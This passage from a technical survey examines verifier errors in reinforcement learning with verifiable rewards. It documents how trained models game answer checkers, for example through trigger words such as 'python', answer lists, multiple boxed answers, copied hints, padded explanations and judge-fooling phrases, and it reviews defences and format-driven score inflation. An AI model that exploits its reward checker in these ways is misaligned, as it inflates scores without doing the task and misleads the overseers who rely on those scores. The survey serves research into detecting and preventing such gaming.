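| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | with TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the benefit of the more lenient reward appears on HardVerify-Math, the test with lenient grading. This is expected if strict grading hides improvements on questions with awkward answers. But HardVerify-Math also has different questions from the other sets, so the table does not separate the effect of grading from that of question type. Grading the same responses with both checkers would separate the two effects.

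### Repairs, their cost and their gain

Because rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, most fixes recheck only the answers they reject. TinyV has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only "True" or "False", which keeps it fast. Huang's hybrid checker uses a reasoning model of the same size, with no extra training for this task, that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. xVerify is a family of models trained to give a verdict directly, and it has also been tested as a training reward.

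| Repair | Extra training time | Gain over the rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV | 6% | 2.6 and 2.8 points |
| Hybrid with an untrained 1.5B model | 25.7% | 2.3 points |
| xVerify | not given | 0.8 points |
| Correcting the gradient | depends on the share of rejections rechecked | 1.4 to 2.4 points |

The gains come from different tests and models, so their order means little. The figures for TinyV are averages over the four test sets above, including the one with lenient grading. The hybrid's gain, from 55.0% to 57.3%, is the difference between the best checkpoints of two runs. In training on the general-science set, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers, a hybrid with a trained verifier raised the score on a graduate-level science test by 3.6 points.

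Instead of replacing the checker, Cai's team adjust the update. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward *r* with

(*r* − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0, as with a perfect checker. But dividing by a small *J* magnifies the noise.

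The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies ∇log π by ρ₁ for an accepted response and by ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. These weights average 0 over correct responses and −0.7 over wrong ones, so the update works only by making wrong responses less likely. To estimate ρ₁, the program sends a random sample of the rejected responses to TinyV. If the checker accepts 500 of 1,000 responses and TinyV overturns 5 of 50 sampled rejections, about 50 of the 500 rejections were wrong, and the estimate of ρ₁ is 50/(500 + 50), or 9%.

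GRPO's normalisation cancels both corrections, since they only shift and rescale a reward that has two possible values. Cai's team therefore bypass that normalisation, which makes it unclear why the corrections help. Random errors leave the average direction of the update correct, and so does subtracting a constant from the reward. The benefit may come from different step sizes, or from dropping the division by the standard deviation, more than from knowing the error rates. In line with this, the forward correction worked about equally well with somewhat wrong rates. In the test with format-dependent errors, the forward correction reached 31.9%, compared with 17.6% without correction. But according to Gupta and Joshi, it failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when it had the true rates.

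### Why a far more accurate checker can add so little

Cai's team also tried using TinyV to overturn rejections without correcting the gradient. This lowered average accuracy for three of their four models compared with the plain rule-based reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. Xu's team had reported clear gains from the same idea, but they trained on questions chosen because Prime Verifier made mistakes on them. Cai's team trained on DeepScaleR, where most answers are easy to check and there are fewer false negatives to recover.

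A checker's accuracy also depends on the answers used to test it. Gupta and Joshi say xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, although using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Huang's team tested the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify on DeepScaleR answers and measured a recall of 0.932, about the same as Math-Verify's 0.935. The two checkers together reached 0.977. If errors were random, the higher recall would raise *J* by only about 4%, and so speed up learning by about the same amount.

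A few extra false positives can cancel such an improvement, especially on hard questions. If 200 of 1,000 responses are right, raising recall by 4 points rewards 8 more right answers, but raising the false-positive rate by 1 point also rewards 8 more wrong ones. *TinyV* does not report its model's false-positive rate, so this calculation is not possible for that model.

The model also adapts to the checker during training. If the checker rejects 0.5 but accepts 1/2, the model soon writes 1/2 more often, and a better checker then has fewer mistakes to correct. This adaptation can't help on questions where the rules reject right answers in almost any form, so a more accurate checker should help most there. That would explain why the hybrid's advantage over Math-Verify in Huang's experiment did not shrink with longer training. If false negatives only slowed learning, the advantage should have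 shrunk.

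## How models learn to game the answer checker

Random checker errors mostly slow learning, but false positives that a model can learn to trigger can do far more damage. Suppose a checker accepts every response that contains a certain word, whether or not the answer is right. The flaw has no effect if the model never writes that word, but if some sampled responses contain it, they earn the reward and training makes similar responses more likely. The word can spread as long as responses that contain it earn more on average than responses without it.

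### What comes with the trigger

The harm depends on what else the model tends to write when it writes the trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measure this with the conditional advantage:

C(*t*) = the mean true advantage of the sampled responses that contain trigger *t*.

A response's true advantage is the one GRPO would compute if the checker made no mistakes. C(*t*) is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same question, and negative if less often. C(*t*) does not depend on the flawed reward, so the reward for the trigger needs a separate calculation.

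In this example, four of eight responses to the milk problem are right, and two of the eight contain the trigger. The true advantage is +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one.

If both of those are right, C(*t*) is +1. The flawed checker accepts the same four responses as a perfect checker would, so the update rewards correct responses, but it also makes the trigger more common. Eventually every response contains the trigger and the checker accepts all eight, so the group provides no training signal and accuracy stops rising.

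If both are wrong, C(*t*) is −1. The checker now accepts six responses, and the two wrong ones receive +0.58 instead of −1. The table shows the average advantage in this group and in a later one, where the trigger appears in six responses, all wrong.

| Group of eight | With the trigger | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with the trigger; 4 of 6 honest attempts right | +0.58 | −0.19 |
| 6 with the trigger; 1 of 2 honest attempts right | +0.38 | −1.13 |

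In the later group, half of the honest attempts are correct, but training still makes honest attempts less likely because the only response the checker rejects is an honest one. As a result, the model loses an ability it had before.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in an otherwise perfect checker, which compared the number in the answer box with the correct result. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two base models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new sums, scored by the checker without the flaws.

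| Planted flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered accuracy by only a few points. The "python" flaw affected few responses at first but destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Models trained with it wrote out a program they could not run, followed by an invented output. Models trained with the "Certainly" flaw opened with that word and then did ordinary arithmetic, so their accuracy rose and then stalled. The same outcomes appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

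The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the checker flaw that ruined the base models did not affect it. Whether a checker's flaw does harm therefore depends on the model being trained.

The team also ran about 60 experiments with three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them show how frequency and conditional advantage interact:

| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | C(*t*) | Final accuracy |
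|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one led to collapse, in which the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. The flawed checker gives both phrases full reward, so based on rewards alone, we would expect both to spread. A rarer phrase can apparently disappear as the model learns to answer correctly without it. All the phrases appeared in 5–15% of responses at the start, so the experiment does not cover phrases that a model hardly ever writes.

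How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" caused a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker.

Comparing average rewards explains much of this. If responses with the trigger are always wrong and the flaw fires with probability *s*, they earn *s* on average, while honest attempts earn their accuracy *q*. The trigger therefore has the advantage only while *s* is greater than *q*. Honest accuracy can reach about 0.9 on these sums, which is above an *s* of 0.5 or 0.8 but below 1. At the start *q* was only about 0.2, so even the trigger with *s* = 0.5 earned more for a while, but *q* probably passed 0.5 before that trigger could spread. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute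 the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but C(*t*) uses true rewards and does not change with how often the flaw fires.

A checker with a lower error rate is not necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues halved a checker's numerical tolerance by accepting near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. The one-sided checker accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. One-sided tolerance probably trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas the errors roughly cancel when the tolerance is two-sided.

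### Long answers and lists

The simplest way to game a real checker is to list many possible answers when the reward measures recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris London Rome Berlin" has a recall of 1, and so does any longer list that includes Paris. Cover exact match has the same flaw. Token F1 gives the four-city list 0.4, and exact match gives it 0.

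Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, trained search agents with recall as one of several candidate rewards and report that it often led to reward hacking. They tried subtracting a penalty for length:

0.2 × log₂( answer length / (8 × reference length) ),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. For a one-token reference, an answer of 16 tokens loses 0.2, but one of 8 tokens loses nothing, so a model can still list several short guesses for free. Their training framework instead uses a 72-billion-parameter language model to judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. Their evaluation still uses recall, which means that a tendency to write long answers would raise the reported score.

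*ZeroSearch* gives the same explanation for the overlong answers that led it to switch its reward from exact match (EM) to F1: the model wrote them "to increase the chance of including the correct answer". But under the strict definition of EM that the paper gives for evaluation, a long answer that contains the correct one scores 0, so lengthening answers could not have increased the reward if training used the same check. Either the training check was looser or the long answers had another cause, and the paper's description of the reward does not settle which. The observation is therefore weak evidence against strict EM, though it fits the behaviour of the R1-Searcher model trained on cover match.

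### Several final answers

A model can also hedge by boxing more than one final answer. Suppose that on the milk problem it gives 616 a probability of 0.6 and 679 a probability of 0.3. If it boxes one answer, it earns at most 0.6 on average. If it boxes both and the checker accepts any match, it earns 0.9 without getting better at arithmetic.

An extractor that reads only the last box removes this gain. But some equations have two solutions, and this extractor would miss one of them. For these questions, the checker has to compare the full set of answers with the full set of references, so that a response with an extra wrong answer gets no reward.

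### Answers reshaped to avoid wrongful rejection

Models also adapt to false negatives, though this is not gaming, since their answers are right. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject right answers that used a common LaTeX bracket, the models stopped using the bracket and reached 85.2% and 93.0%, almost the same as with a perfect checker.

A more extreme checker rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. After a long delay, both improved at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case, in which models appended a box command to pass Math-Verify. The reward is accurate in these cases, but the responses may be harder for people to read.

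### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules are correct, so the checker tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly instead of comparing its text with a reference.

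This check also accepts a list of answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". Such a list labels every given train correctly but can't be used to classify any other train. Some outputs made the list look like a rule, for example "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", which names individual cars instead of a property they share.

Helff and colleagues detect these outputs by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other properties, and checking the same output again. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist.

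OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff's team classify as trained without it, produced none. The lists were more common on harder tasks, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They were also more common when models used more computation per answer. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

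These model families differ in much more than RLVR, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Helff and colleagues isolated it in a controlled experiment by training two copies of one model with the same procedure but different checkers. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the score on the renamed task, and it kept growing. According to Gupta and Joshi, this gap appeared at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The gap stayed near zero in the copy trained with the renaming check as the reward.

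The team suggest that training may favour hiding the exploit as well as using it. The disguised lists are weak evidence for this, because the instructions ask for a rule, and a model that has learned to follow the requested format would phrase a list as a rule even without any pressure to conceal it.

### Scoring every response with an exact checker

In most real training runs, nobody knows how many of the responses the checker accepts are correct. Two 2026 studies used tasks where a program can count them exactly, then trained models on a flawed reward and recorded the true score alongside it.

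In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, a sequence of digits to replace according to rules. The checker read only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

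Let *p* be the share of responses the checker accepts and *h* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of responses that are both accepted and correct is *p*(1 − *h*). If *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the reward rises but this share falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The reward depends only on *p*, so a rise in *h* does not reduce it.

Copied answers and correct work both earn a reward of 1, so the reward itself does not favour copying. Moya and colleagues attribute the shift towards copying to the model parameters that different responses share. An update that makes correct responses more likely can increase the probability of copied ones even more, and as copying becomes more common, it contributes more to the next update. In simpler simulations, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell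 throughout at 50%. The language-model experiment also began at 50%, so it shows that GRPO can amplify an exploit the model already uses, but not that GRPO would have produced the exploit on its own.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations instead of final answers. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must state which features determined the decision. The researchers know the full program, so they can compute the correct features and score the model's list by F1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either this exact reward or a degraded one. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

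| Reward in training | Training reward at the end | True score on new cases | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |
| Allow/block decision only | 1.00 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Cited features suffice for the decision | 1.00 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.52 | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |

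The two rewards that ignore irrelevant features led the model to pad its explanations, just as rewarding recall encourages long answers. In one response late in training, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. If no other features are relevant, recall is 1 but F1 is only 2 × 3 / (8 + 3) = 0.55.

Random errors did about as much damage here, partly because a 15% error rate on each of ten features affects about 80% of responses. But the training reward was visibly low with random errors. With padding it was almost perfect, as it was with the judge that did no measurable harm, so the training reward alone was not enough to tell padding apart from that judge.

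Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other software, another base model and different numerical precision. Training with the reward for sufficient features gave a lower true score than exact training in all ten repetitions, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The difference was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the main experiment. The repetitions therefore give good support for the direction of the effect within this task, but not for its size.

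### Leaky tests that did little harm

Rewarding wrong responses does not always make a model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks from the MBPP dataset. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version of the dataset has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extended tests, using the same tasks, five seeds and 400 steps for both, and chose the main analyses in advance.

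The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the other models, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded responses that had failed the extended tests and found that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extended tests.

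The wrong programs shared no common trick for passing the tests. In the largest category of errors, none of the 55 distinct wrong programs showed any sign of an exploit, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. A program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task earns no reward on the next, whereas writing "python" or copying a hint works on every task. The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow, even in a run twice as long.

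Two other model families showed no larger loss. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, might find a general exploit. Within these limits, the study is strong evidence that the number of wrong rewards is a poor predictor of the harm they do.

### When a language model judges the answers

A language-model judge can recognise right answers that rules reject, but it tends to accept wrong ones. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi report on the MATH-500 test set, a rule-based checker had no false positives and a 10.4% false-negative rate, while a language model had a 33.6% false-positive rate and a 16.2% false-negative rate.

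Very simple responses can also trigger false positives from a judge. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, got judges to approve responses containing only a colon or a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. Averaged over such phrases, the false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. These triggers work on any question and take only a few tokens to write. In a training run against a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs became only "Thought Process:", with no reasoning or answer.

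The survey also reports experiments by Li and colleagues in which training on MATH collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds within about 170 steps, mostly to empty responses. The other five seeds did not collapse, which suggests that chance determines whether the model samples the exploit often enough early in training to learn it.

The risk remains even when the judge only rechecks answers that the rules reject. A rule-based checker rejects an empty response because it finds no answer, and that rejection sends the response to the judge. The design of the judge may help. In experiments by Huang's team, models gamed a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning, but not a judge that gives its verdict directly. With the judge that writes out its reasoning, reward and true accuracy separated near step 450.

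The judge used by Arunkumar and colleagues did not lead to gaming either. It identified which features an explanation cited, and a program then calculated the reward. In the team's audit after training, the judge preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time. A judge can be safe to train on, but the evidence comes from a single run with one judge and one task.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their judge to reject the phrases that had fooled it. The mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses seen across two datasets no longer occurred. A new search still found phrases that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

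### Defences and their results

Requiring one answer in a fixed place stops a model from earning reward with text elsewhere in the response or with several boxed answers, but it does not fix a bad comparison with the reference answer. Wu and colleagues extracted the final answer before computing recall, and the model still gamed the reward. Moya's checker always read the same place, but it read only two digits. The answer field therefore needs to contain the whole answer and nothing else, and the comparison needs to penalise extra content, as EM and F1 do.

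Structural checks test whether a response has a property that an exploit lacks. The renaming check eliminated the gap between reward and true score in the train experiment. It works because a real rule remains valid when the names change. A bare number such as 616 has no comparable property to test, so the method does not directly apply to short answers.

Developers can also look for flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many varied inputs to find wrong responses that it accepts. For example, a code checker may treat printed output as proof that a program works. Zhang used an audit that took fewer resources, based on 16 responses per task from the untrained model. It predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But this kind of audit can only find exploits that the untrained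 model already produces.

Periodic scoring by a trusted checker during training can limit the damage from a flawed one. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one on some steps. For flaws that had made accuracy stall, using the perfect checker on one step in ten restored most of the improvement, but more slowly. For the flaw that had made accuracy collapse, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

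The trigger usually remained in the model's responses. Once every response contains it, the flawed checker accepts everything and contributes no training signal, so the model learns only from the trusted steps. Accuracy can still improve if the trigger can appear alongside a correct solution. Recovery therefore doesn't require a low false-positive rate, although the model may keep including the useless trigger.

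Moya and colleagues instead check a random share of the accepted responses and use the results to adjust each update. The adjustment makes the wrong responses they find less likely, but they first remove the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. The second result is more useful, because anyone who can check every response could use the results of those checks as the reward.

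They also prove that the training record alone cannot replace such checks. If the only information about correctness is the checker's verdict, the record looks the same whether all accepted responses are right or some are wrong. Any method that reduces gaming without also reducing correct responses must use other knowledge of what is correct.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

A learned exploit can carry over to new tasks of the same type. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies with features it had never seen. It still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. But it had the highest average F1 of the models tested, because citing almost everything scored well on these policies.

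Fine-tuning can also teach a model an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the models began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

A broader concern is that a model that learns to exploit its reward can become misaligned more generally, behaving badly in situations unrelated to the exploit. This is Zhang's summary of the finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The models' exploits in that study bypassed the tests for computer programs, which is recognisably cheating. Padding an answer or finding a form that the extractor accepts may not resemble cheating in the same way, and Zhang points out that ordinary wrong programs do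 not resemble it either. The result is therefore a reason to test whether gaming an answer checker has similar effects, but it does not show that it does.

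## When the reward and the metric share one checker

Researchers discovered most of the exploits described so far because they had a second, better checker. Many open training setups have only one checker, which computes both the reward during training and the accuracy reported afterwards.

When the same checker computes the reward and the metric, gaming it raises both. A separate metric can reveal the gaming because the reward rises and the metric does not. Egashira's perfect checker scored the models trained with the "Certainly" flaw at 54% to 64% on new sums, but the flawed checker would have scored them close to 100%. Testing on new questions with the flawed checker would not have exposed the flaw, since the word earns credit on those too.

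### How format alone can double a score

A shared checker can mislead even when the model isn't exploiting it. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly but puts only half of its answers in the location the extractor reads. If correctness and placement are independent, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Training that only teaches the model to put every answer in that location doubles both the reward and the reported accuracy to 60%, although the model solves no more questions.

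If correctness and readability are not independent, the starting score could range from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the right answers are in the readable half. Improving the format alone would then add 10 to 50 points.

### One small model and three extractors

In a small 2026 experiment, one researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight responses to each. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and a final answer inside answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags. Another rewarded a lenient match, which looks for the correct number anywhere in the response. A third combined the two, with weights of 0.3 for the tags and 0.7 for the match. The table shows accuracy on 50 other problems, with the last number in each response taken as the answer.

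| Reward | Responses with tags, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8% to 100% | 22.8% to 2.5% |
| Lenient match | 39.0% to 6.2% | 25.8% to 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% to 83.8% | 25.8% to 32.5% |

With the tag reward, accuracy had already fallen to 6.0% after 20 steps. Almost every response had tags by then, so anyone who logged only the reward would have seen what looked like a perfect run. From then on, the rewards were nearly equal and gave no signal that could restore accuracy.

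The lenient-match run could have looked like a failure under an extractor that reads only tagged answers, because at most 6.2% of its final responses could have counted as correct, compared with about 10% before training.

The researcher then audited three extractors on 500 responses from the untrained model. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each response. In a separate check, its answers matched the researcher's in 48 of 50 cases, and the researcher had made mistakes in the other two. Based on the answers it identified, 140 of the 500 responses (28.0%) were right. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts.

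| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient match | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Tags only | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

The score measured with the tag extractor could rise by almost 19 points without any improvement in arithmetic. When the researcher used the extractor as the reward, that score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Before training, 24% of the tagged answers were right. At that rate, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 21.3%, so about two-thirds of the gain may come from formatting.

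The researcher expected the most accurate extractor to be the best reward as well. The results depended on how the trained models were scored:

| Reward in training | Greedy decoding, language-model judge | Sampled responses, last number |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Lenient match | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Tags only | 48.0% | 28.2% |

Among the trained models, the one rewarded through the tag extractor ranks first under greedy decoding and last with sampled responses. The difference in decoding may not fully explain this reversal, because the two columns also extract answers differently.

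The greedy scores come from only 50 questions. At 46%, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50) = 0.070, and the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 60%. The fall to 32% is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference if we treat the two scores as independent. Since both models answered the same questions, a paired test could be more sensitive. In that test, the net loss of seven questions would be significant at the 5% level only if the trained model solved at most one question that the untrained model missed.

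Each run also used a single seed, which is too few to rank the extractors as rewards. The runs do show that a format reward can coincide with a collapse in measured accuracy, because a fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is far larger than the sampling error. However, the researcher measured that fall with the last-number extractor, which was audited only on responses generated before training. A model trained to produce tags might end its responses differently, so part of the fall could come from answers that the extractor misread.

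### The same answers in a different place

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) reported much larger measurements on released models, scoring the same stored responses with several extractors. The models were trained on mathematics with RLVR and tested on multiple-choice questions from other fields, where researchers often read a gain as a sign that reasoning skill has transferred.

On one question about running speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and its RLVR-trained successor ended with a boxed B. Both answers are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers misses the base model's. The table shows the gain from training under each extractor, measured for these two models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test.

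| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | 30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | 30.6 |
| Lyu's own | box, or an answer stated in the text | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu defines the format gain as the reported gain minus the gain under his own extractor, which applies the same rules to both models. Here the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The 9.8-point gain is itself too high, because Lyu's extractor missed some of the base model's answers that the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found.

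Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's. The format gain made up 82% of the total, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the share only from 82% to 79%, because the trained models still used boxes more often than the base models.

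The effect was close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K for extractors that read the last box, because the base models already boxed nearly all their answers there. It also disappeared for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, where the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). One pair is not enough to tell whether size, training method or base model made the difference.

These percentages do not apply directly to published results, because Lyu used his own prompts and applied box-reading extractors to tests for which their developers had not used them. In a pilot with a different prompt, the format share for one pair on one test was only 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the main prompts. But at least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that he surveyed came from extracting answers from generated text, so the same problem can arise in them.

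Format gains can also occur on the type of question used in training. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 64.3 points under a strict scorer but only 4.6 under a lenient one. For SmolLM2, the gains were 31.3 and 5.2 points. People also scored samples of the answers, but every interval for the human-scored gain included zero, so they could not establish that the models had become more accurate.

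### Baselines that start too low

The reported gain from training also depends on how accurately the untrained model is evaluated. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untrained models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with official scores or standardised re-evaluations. They found that most of the papers had reported much too low a score for the untrained model. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's official or re-evaluated score. They suggest that wrong formats, poor answer parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures and short length limits contributed to the low scores.

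For example, one of the papers reported a starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the re-evaluation used by Chandak's team gave 64.3%. The paper's final score of 78.5% is a gain of 29.1 points over the lower baseline but only 14.2 over the higher one.

A weakness of this comparison is that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the gain would not shrink. The team could not test this because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not publicly available. Their evidence therefore casts doubt on the size of the gains without showing what the true gains are. Lyu's method avoids the problem by re-scoring both models.

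Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated released models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The scores below are for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

| Model | Originally reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 37.0% |
| OpenRS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 29.7% |
| II-1.5B | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| FastCuRL-1.5B | 43.1% | 36.3% |

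The test is so small that one question is worth 3.3 points, and changing only the random seed at evaluation gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The team therefore recommends averaging at least 30 evaluation runs, though they used 10 to limit computation. They then compared each trained model with its starting model question by question.

Most of the early models trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B did not improve significantly, although DeepScaleR and FastCuRL did on many tests. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 base models gave significant gains, especially on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, but these were often no larger than the gains from ordinary instruction tuning. Gains on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025. Supervised fine-tuning transferred better, but it used solutions written by larger models, so the two methods were not compared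 on equal data.

These findings fit Lyu's, since the base models already boxed their mathematics answers, so format could explain little of the gain there. However, common conditions do not remove every format effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise evaluators to use an extractor that handles different forms of an answer, so that formatting changes do not count as progress.

### Why random rewards can raise accuracy

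*Spurious Rewards* (2025) is the best-known challenge to the idea that a higher score shows what a model learned from its reward. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that carried little or no correct information, and measured the gain on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
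| A selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Wrong and random rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the gain did not require correct rewards. A random reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so *J* is 0, and plain REINFORCE would on average leave the model unchanged.

The low starting score is one likely reason for the gain. Random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only 6.5 points above the re-evaluated baseline of 64.3%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% (apparently percentage points) over the default prompt. Changing the prompt could therefore raise the score almost as much as training on random rewards.

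Training on random rewards changes the model, and a later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.5 has an allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6. If its probability leaves that range, the algorithm ignores rewards that would push it further out but still applies those that push it back. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit can counter a large fall in its probability but not a rise. As a result, random rewards tend to strengthen what the model already does most often.

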